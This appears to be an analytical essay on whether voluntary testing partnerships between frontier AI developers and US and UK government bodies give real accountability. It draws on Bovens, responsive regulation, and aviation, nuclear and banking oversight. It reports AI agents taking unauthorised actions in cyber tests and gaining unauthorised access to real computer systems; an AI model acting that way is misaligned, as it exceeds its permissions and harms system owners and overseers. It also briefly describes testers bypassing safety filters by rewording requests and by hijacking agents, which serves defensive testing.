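# Government partnership as a form of accountability for frontier AI developers

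## Accountability, partnership, transparency and verification explained

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 they have worked with governments, notably those of the United States and Britain, through a growing set of voluntary arrangements. They give government testers access to new models, sign safety pledges and share information about what their systems can do. A government partnership is a continuing arrangement in which a developer agrees to give a government access, information or help without being legally compelled to. Officials and companies often present these partnerships as a form of oversight. Whether they are depends on what oversight must include, a question that scholars of public administration had studied well before the first frontier model.

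### What accountability requires

In everyday politics, "accountability" is mostly a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Utrecht scholar Mark Bovens compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower concept that one can look for in practice. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body such as a parliament, court or audit office.

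The definition has three parts: information, then questioning and judgement, then consequences. Scholars disagree about whether consequences are necessary, since reporting and debate could be considered enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, an actor who faces no possibility of a sanction is merely supplying information. The sanction may never be used, and it does not have to be legal. A fine counts, but so do a veto over the actor's decision, a forced resignation or ruinous publicity. The forum also does not have to impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman or a national audit office can usually only expose problems and recommend action, and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister in charge.

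Under this definition, publishing documents is not accountability, because no particular forum has to read them or ask about them. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability. Control is broader than accountability, because a government can steer a company with an order or a subsidy without ever asking it to justify anything.

Voluntary arrangements are a harder case, and partnerships depend on how one decides it. Bovens accepts that an actor can take an obligation on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and not be free to give whatever account it likes. So a testing agreement does not fail merely because the developer chose to sign it. It fails if the developer, having signed, can still pick what to show. (Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but little in the definition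 depends on that. He notes that courts and professional associations hold people to account without ever having delegated any power to them, and a government agency stands in much the same position towards a private company.)

Put as questions, the three parts make a test for any arrangement between a developer and an overseer, the accountability test:

1. What must the developer disclose, and to whom?
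2. Who can question the disclosure and check it?
3. What follows a failure?

The word "check" in the second question goes a little beyond Bovens. A parliament can judge a minister's explanation of a vote in Brussels largely by hearing it, but if a developer claims that its model will refuse to help hackers, someone has to test the model to check.

### Three routes for one discovery

Partnership is one of three main ways to get information from a developer. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to publish or report specified information about models, safety practices or incidents. In independent verification, a developer's claims are checked by a body that neither the developer nor the government agency concerned controls. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, treats the three separately, with one section for the government's testing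 centre, another for transparency and a third for audits by independent verification organisations.

| | Government partnership | Transparency requirement | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the developer takes part | It has agreed to | The law obliges it to | A contract or a law provides for it |
| Who receives the information | The agency, usually in confidence | The public, or an authority that the law names | The verifier, then whoever is entitled to its report |
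| Who checks it | The agency's own testers | Any reader, but without access to the model | The verifier, with access to the model or to records |
| Who can act on it | The agency, by advice or persuasion unless another law gives it more | The authority that enforces the duty; readers, through the press, the market and politics | A board, regulator, court or customer that relies on the report |

An invented case helps show the differences. Larkfield, a developer, is six weeks from releasing a new model. Its engineers place the model in a replica of a corporate network with one ordinary employee's password, and by evening the model controls every machine. Larkfield adds a filter meant to block hacking requests. Its managers want to keep the release date.

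Suppose first that Larkfield has a partnership. It tells a government agency what its engineers found and gives the agency access to the model, perhaps under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive a model. The government's testers know things about real attacks that Larkfield does not. Within a week they get past the filter by rewording their requests, and they recommend delaying the release. Larkfield may well agree. If it does not, the officials can argue, warn other agencies or end the cooperation, but the order does not create a licence that they could refuse to grant. The firms whose networks are at risk may never hear of the recommendation.

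Under a transparency requirement, Larkfield would instead have to publish a summary of its safety tests before release. Security staff, journalists, insurers and rival companies would learn that the model can take over a network, and some of them would prepare for it. But none of them would have tested the filter, so they would have only Larkfield's word that it works, and the company has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker. A prosecutor could pursue Larkfield for a false or missing summary. If the summary is honest, Larkfield has complied with this law and can release the model even though the filter is weak.

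With independent verification, an outside assessor repeats the network test, tries the filter and reads the engineers' records. It also finds that the filter fails. Unlike the government's testers, it has no ministry to please and no relationship with industry to protect, at least if its contract and funding are sound. It has also used the model, which the newspaper reader has not. However, it cannot halt the release. If only Larkfield's board gets the report, the board can suppress it. But if a regulator with power to delay the release also gets it, Larkfield faces all three parts of the accountability test.

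### The American and British testing bodies

The US government's main testing body is CAISI, a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the name the centre took in autumn 2026, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The page lists no power to fine a developer or hold back a model. It describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government and also gives it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre is also weak as an institution. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for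 AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, Garance Burke put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent head. Two former officials told Burke that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Burke also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too sweeping, because NIST still lists new guidance from it, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027. In August, Congress began asking about the disappearance of the centre's reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which matter more to outsiders than the guidance does.

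CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is the older model for such bodies. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and it took its present name in 2025. It is a research organisation inside central government that studies the risks of advanced AI, tests models and develops ways to reduce those risks. Like CAISI, it relies mostly on access that developers give voluntarily. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, based on figures in ABC News, although most of the leading developers are American. The two bodies also work together, and when the American body signed its first testing agreements, it planned to collaborate closely with the British institute on giving the companies safety feedback.

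### From pledges to a task force, 2023–2026

The American arrangements began in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, according to a government fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. An executive order the same year led to the US AI Safety Institute, which announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quoted Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public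 accountability towards speed and competition. Testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under revised terms, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The June order, number 14409, followed. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that uses "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as Zachary Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Its job is to put the Accord into practice, according to Ryan Daws in *CFR outlines priorities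 for White House AI task force* (2026).

### Why people disagree about partnership

One argument for partnership is that it gives the government information that is hard to get any other way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models the public had never seen. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. No company could post such a model publicly for everyone to examine. A partnership can therefore do better than a publication law on the first question of the accountability test, as long as a government agency is an acceptable audience.

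In August 2026, Emily Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House would show its framework for reviewing frontier models only to selected companies, and not to the public. The following month, 28 organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, objected in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted the review's standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that if only the largest companies knew the rules, this could lead to capture, in which an overseer is steered away from the public interest.

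The signatories were asking the government to account for its own actions, which is separate from a developer's accountability to an agency. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which agencies answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and members of parliament to voters. An agency could question a developer sharply in private without Congress or the public having any way to know whether it had. Joint work also makes it harder to assign blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If a model that officials have tested later causes damage, the developer can cite the test, while the officials can say that the decision to release the model was never theirs.

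A forum in Bovens's sense can meet behind closed doors, so secrecy alone does not rule out partnership as a form of accountability. The lack of a penalty is a more serious problem, and secrecy makes it worse. An agency that cannot fine anyone has to rely on informal consequences, and the most obvious one, bad publicity, requires outsiders to learn what happened. Defenders can answer that governments have other means of pressure, such as the threat of legislation. The Accord does mention future "laws or regulations", which, as Basu noted, keeps a tougher regime possible. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much a developer fears that threat, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' promises.

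## Does partnership give a government real oversight?

### What companies and officials claim

OpenAI made an early version of the case for partnership in March 2025, in a submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that the Commerce Department oversee a partnership open to companies "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies would give officials access to their models and share what they had learned. In return, they would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane wrote that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but the proposed partnership included no penalty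 for companies that failed to do so.

Six months later, OpenAI made the claim that partnership produces accountability, writing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that outside experts' analysis "builds accountability and trust" in its systems. Its first example was CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws, which the testers at first thought nobody could exploit. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the second example, UK AISI spent months attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. It submitted more than a dozen detailed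 reports, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained some of its filters in response.

Anthropic published a similar account the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had bypassed the company's filters in several ways, and one attack led it to redesign the safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Isaac and Larter (2025) of Google DeepMind described two years of testing with the UK institute in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* and announced that the partnership would now include joint research and publications. Microsoft made the broadest claim about why governments are needed, arguing in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it has to test for national security risks with governments because only they and their agencies have the necessary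 expertise.

Officials claim less than oversight for these partnerships. NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. The British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists informing governments about risks and helping developers secure their systems as the two purposes of its work. Neither body promises to pass judgement on a developer. The White House fact sheet on the June 2026 executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them".

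The 2025 episodes are good evidence that government testers find flaws the companies have missed and that the companies then fix them, but they are weaker evidence of accountability. At least in the ChatGPT Agent case, the fix was quick, so we don't know what OpenAI would have done if CAISI's finding had called for a three-month delay. The public also knows about these episodes mainly from the companies, and a developer that had ignored a finding would be unlikely to publicize it. When NIST described CAISI's achievements, it referred readers to the two companies' blog posts, as did the British institute.

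By mid-2026 the leading developers were asking for more than voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework centred on a stronger CAISI. Under the full proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and admitted that OpenAI was now backing some state bills it had not endorsed before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in June. He wanted mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which expected critics to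 accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. ARI rejects any system that rests on the developers' own standards, and argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that standards must be mandatory and enforceable, partly because developers have backslid on earlier safety commitments.

The White House is probably the most important remaining defender of the view that voluntary cooperation is enough. In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported.

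### The arguments for partnership

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a willing developer can provide information and access that no legislator would have thought to demand. Anthropic gave government testers prototypes of safeguards, documents listing known weaknesses and direct access to the scores its filters produced. OpenAI let the British testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers could therefore find weaknesses much faster than real attackers, who have none of these advantages.

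But the developer knows more than the government and also decides what to share. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving the model's predecessor, Mythos 5. No public evidence links the two events. Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations at the time, and the British government said that the collaboration continued. Still, the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction, and this time it could not require access. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is also unenforceable, because its *Memorandum of Understanding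 between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) with Britain's science and technology department is "voluntary, not legally binding". Defenders of partnership can reply that a law might compel a company to hand over a model but could not compel its engineers to be helpful. That seems right, but it is a reason to add voluntary help to a legal minimum rather than to rely on goodwill for both.

Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse its model Claude for nuclear purposes. The two probably could not have done this work in public. But the danger usually lies in the details, so officials can keep an attack method secret and still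 announce that they tested a model, found a serious problem and asked for a repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have described in general terms how testers beat their safeguards. They did so after fixing the flaws, however, and even a bare warning about an unfixed flaw could help an attacker know where to look. That is a good reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the findings forever.

Defenders of partnership also point out that legislation is slow. CAISI renegotiated its agreements to fit a new administration's priorities without waiting for Congress, and NIST says the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances. Anthropic likewise writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the policymaking process "was built for a slower world", but it concludes that government needs more legal authority. Some legislatures have moved fairly fast, with California, New York and Illinois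 all passing frontier safety laws by July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. So the delay may come less from the legislative process than from opposition to strict laws.

Acting without a statute also has drawbacks. According to ARI, in June 2026 the administration in effect restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before finishing a framework for deciding such cases. A month later, Lehane (2026) complained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system. A statute could avoid both problems by requiring developers to submit to testing and letting an agency update the tests.

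Officials also gain expertise from partnership by working with the models, and a government that has never tested one will write poor rules about testing. Lehane similarly argued that federal experts, with their access to classified systems, were better placed than the states to carry out highly technical reviews. But the government loses this expertise when officials leave. ABC News reported that the administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Expertise also cannot replace a say over releases. Still, a regulator with strong powers but no engineers would have to take the company's word for almost everything, so it makes sense to build expertise early. Mandatory systems need this preparation too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises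 OpenAI's blueprint for listing obligations without stating what has to be in place before they can work.

Finally, repeated dealing is supposed to encourage candour, because people tend to speak more freely to someone they know and will meet again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that long collaborations uncover more than single tests, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with the government teams at critical times. But a developer may share many technical details and withhold the one that would delay a launch, particularly if the agency could do nothing about it. Scholars of regulation have long asked whether friendly contact produces candour without any threat behind it.

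### Cooperation with penalties behind it

The best-known answer comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted to move past the dispute over whether regulators should persuade companies or punish them. They advise regulators to begin with cooperation, escalate if a company cheats, and forgive it when it returns to good behaviour.

In an example by the political scientist John Scholz, an agency wants a firm to remove sulphur from its emissions. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or insist on every rule.

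| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, the firm will therefore evade and the agency will be strict. They will end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. If the two sides expect to keep meeting, the agency can do better with tit for tat, which means staying flexible while the firm complies, enforcing strictly after it evades, and becoming flexible again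 once it improves.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that companies care about more than money. In fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite saw managers make expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted, because the law required them or because they agreed that residents would benefit. Treating such people as suspects insults them and can destroy their goodwill. But companies without such scruples will exploit a regulator who only ever persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

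To make that threat credible, an agency needs an enforcement pyramid, a ladder of responses that grow harsher and rarer towards the top. One example rises from persuasion through a warning letter, civil fines and criminal prosecution to the suspension and then the permanent loss of a licence. The middle steps matter because an agency whose only sanction is to close a company down will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows this. Braithwaite and a colleague had also studied 96 Australian regulators and identified a group, labelled "benign big guns", that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved better results, so the idea that great power helps a regulator succeed by gentle means remains a theory.

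In the United States, CAISI works at the bottom of the pyramid, where it tests and advises. The restrictions of June 2026 suggest that the administration can also take drastic action when it is alarmed enough. Officials have little between these two extremes that they could use against a developer that, say, withheld one test result. This kind of partnership includes the cooperation that responsive regulation calls for, but lacks most of the enforcement that is supposed to keep that cooperation honest.

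Adding penalties would not solve everything. Regular contact between the same people helps cooperation develop, but it also gives a company time to win over its regulator, or even to bribe one. Agencies have traditionally dealt with this by rotating staff, which disrupts the relationships that made cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism instead. A public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party, with three rights:

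- to see all the information that the regulator sees,
- to take part in the negotiations,
- to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator does not act.

Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meetings, receives the report and can take the case further if the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running.

The third party need not be a charity. The authors suggest that car rental firms could push for better cars, since they suffer when cars are bad. For AI models with dangerous hacking skills, an association of hospitals or water utilities might fill the same role. It would need money to hire experts, who would need security clearances. The White House's confidential review framework is far from this arrangement. Tripartism can still fail if industry wins over the public-interest group, so the authors argue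 that rival groups must be able to compete for its seat. The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* finds this too hopeful, arguing that the two authors underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. That objection has some force in AI policy, where few groups could afford the necessary expertise and some might look to the industry for funding.

### When disclosure is cheaper than silence

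A small calculation shows why penalties affect how open developers are with the government. Larkfield, the invented developer whose model took over a test network, discovers that the filter it added is easy to get around, and no outsider knows. Larkfield can tell the government and repair the filter, or say nothing and hope the flaw goes unnoticed.

Let the repair cost *c* and the penalty for the flaw be *F*. If Larkfield comes forward, the government reduces the penalty by a share *d*. If it hides the flaw, there is a probability *q* that someone finds it, and Larkfield then has to pay for the repair and the full penalty. Disclosure is cheaper when

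c + (1 − d)F < q(c + F)

Suppose the repair costs $10 million, the penalty is $100 million and disclosure cuts the penalty by 90 percent. Disclosing then costs 10 + 10 = $20 million. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, hiding costs 0.3 × 110 = $33 million on average, so Larkfield should disclose. At 10 percent, hiding costs only $11 million on average, so staying silent is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is about 18 percent.

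| Penalty ($ million) | Reduction for disclosure | Chance of discovery | Cost of disclosing ($ million) | Expected cost of hiding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 30% | 20 | 33 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 20 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 0 | none to give | 90% | 10 | 9 |

If a dishonest company has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and an honest one still has to pay a tenth of the penalty, raising the penalty tenfold does not help, because the amount the honest company pays rises as fast as the dishonest company's expected penalty. Rearranging the condition gives (1 − q)c < (q + d − 1)F. If the chance of discovery, *q*, and the reduction for honesty, *d*, add up to 1 or less, no penalty is large enough, and the government has to offer a bigger reduction or improve the odds of discovery.

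When the penalty *F* is zero, a developer loses *c* by disclosing and an expected *qc* by hiding, where *q* is the probability of discovery. It therefore loses less by hiding unless discovery is certain. This is roughly the situation under a purely voluntary testing agreement. Good government testers raise *q*, perhaps by a lot, but while *F* stays at zero this only narrows the gap between the two losses. A developer that can withhold a model from testing also has some control over *q*.

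The ChatGPT Agent case does not contradict this. OpenAI acted quickly even though it faced no fine under its agreement, but CAISI had found the flaws, so OpenAI could no longer choose whether to disclose or hide them.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter to companies, including reputation. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives whose companies had been through public scandals. Most of the companies had not suffered serious financial damage, but the executives still cared deeply about their reputation. A developer might therefore disclose a flaw early to avoid a scandal later. This incentive is stronger when outsiders are likely to learn about hidden flaws, which is one reason the loss of CAISI's public reports matters.

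Conscience can also outweigh incentives, as it did for some of the nursing home managers. AI developers sometimes volunteer bad news. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company acted on principle or out of concern for its reputation, or whether state reporting laws played a part.

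Liability is easier to quantify. If Larkfield's hidden flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing $200 million in court damages, that adds $10 million to the expected cost of hiding it. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, hiding then costs $21 million instead of $11 million, and disclosing at $20 million becomes slightly cheaper. The threat of lawsuits can therefore partly substitute for a fine, even where the agency has no power to impose one. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would have weakened this incentive by offering liability protection to companies that joined the partnership.

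Government contracts can strengthen or weaken oversight. A company that wants to sell to the state has a reason to be a trustworthy partner. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both security research and a possible "Gemini for Government" service, although it states that taking part will not affect future procurement. But officials can also withdraw business for reasons unrelated to hidden flaws. According to the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*, the administration sought to bar all federal agencies and contractors from dealing with Anthropic because the company insisted on keeping some guardrails on how its models are used. A developer that fears such treatment may become more careful to please officials and less willing to bring them bad news.

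## What partnerships in aviation, nuclear power, banking and chemicals achieved

American airlines, reactor operators, banks and chemical manufacturers have worked for decades under some form of cooperative oversight, and their experience helps show when companies report problems to the officials who oversee them. Most of these arrangements have a licence or a statute behind them, unlike AI testing agreements. The evidence is uneven. Economists have compared thousands of chemical plants inside and outside a voluntary programme, but the evidence on aircraft, reactors and banks comes mainly from investigations and interviews. These can explain how an arrangement worked but can't prove what would have happened under a different one.

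### Aviation: pilots who confess and engineers who certify their own employer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a scheme for reporting such errors, but pilots disliked reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, but crimes and accidents get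 no protection.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports. This is good evidence that people are candid, but it is poor evidence of how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report because the FAA can otherwise punish them.

The FAA also depends on cooperation when it approves new aircraft. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf while the company still pays them. These employees are supposed to handle familiar, low-risk work, which frees the FAA's own staff for anything new or critical to safety.

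This division of labour broke down on the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third, to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The aircraft contained new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and acted on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

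People at Boeing had known about much of the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan. Another later asked, but only inside Boeing, whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble.

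Some of these omissions didn't break FAA rules, because nobody had required the representatives to pass such information on. The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA had weaknesses of its own. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. In other cases FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for instance over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a later survey, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety. The House committee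 described the result as regulatory capture.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the most damaging details come from Boeing's own emails and test records. A better objection is that flying had long been very safe under delegation. The FAA has delegated such work for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The crashes are therefore stronger evidence against letting a company vouch for a new, safety-critical system than against delegation in general.

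Congress seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020, it kept the system of delegation and ordered an expert panel to review it. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, as AVweb reported in *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The law also created penalties for interfering with those employees, protected whistleblowers and authorised more than $75 million for the FAA's technical staff. It is hard to tell how well this has worked. A fuselage panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, but the cause was missing bolts, which was a failure of assembly rather than design approval.

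### Nuclear power: operators who policed one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened every company that owned an American reactor, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared danger. Within months the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. The grades stay confidential, but the heads of the other companies learn who is lagging. A bad grade seriously embarrasses a chief executive in front of the only people who fully understand it.

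Rees based his account on well over one hundred interviews and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His study has no comparison group because every plant was in the system. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, mention this as a general difficulty in concentrated industries, where nearly every firm joins a programme at the same time. The government was also tightening its own oversight in those years, which may explain some of the improvement Rees saw.

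Nuclear operators faced pressure from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as well as from their peers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore knew that the NRC could step in if they ignored their peers.

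The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every plant. The operator must give them office space and the same access as its employees, and the NRC moves them to other sites after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. They can walk into the control room on an ordinary day and see whether the plant matches its paperwork.

Even so, having inspectors on site did not guarantee that they checked everything. In 1996 the watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. POGO campaigns against lax regulation, and the unverified improvements may still have been sound. But its complaint is consistent with The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, which describes tougher enforcement after 1979 and then an attack on it by a Republican Congress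 in the 1990s. INPO could do little about that, and its threat to call in the NRC would carry less weight if the NRC grew weaker.

### Banking: examiners who saw a great deal and did little

The New York Fed, the regional central bank that supervises many of the largest American banks, stationed teams of examiners inside those banks. They could read internal records and question managers. Most of what such examiners learn becomes confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator and which a bank may not publish without permission. The secrecy has a sensible purpose. Banks can be frank with examiners, and a bad grade does not leak out and frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. (Some AI developers now let outside assessors work inside the company, and people have likened them to bank examiners.)

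After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done better. Beim had free access to the staff and delivered a 27-page report in 2009, which ProPublica described in *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). He found that managers wanted consensus and that successive layers of review watered down examiners' findings. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Excessive secrecy gave power to gatekeepers, who used it to protect the banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation but gave no argument for doing so, and he refused.

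Beim studied a single institution through interviews, so he could show what deference looked like there but not how much it had contributed to the crisis. His findings still suggest that access and legal power are not enough. The New York Fed's examiners had closer access to the banks than most government testers have to AI developers, and the Federal Reserve could order a bank to change its behaviour. The trouble arose between the examiners who noticed something and the managers who had to act on it, where no outsider could see.

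It is unclear whether the report changed much. A former examiner's secret recordings led to the 2014 story. *Senate Hearing 113-570*, the record of a U.S. Senate hearing that year, includes a complaint that the New York Fed seemed to be back to "business as usual".

### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

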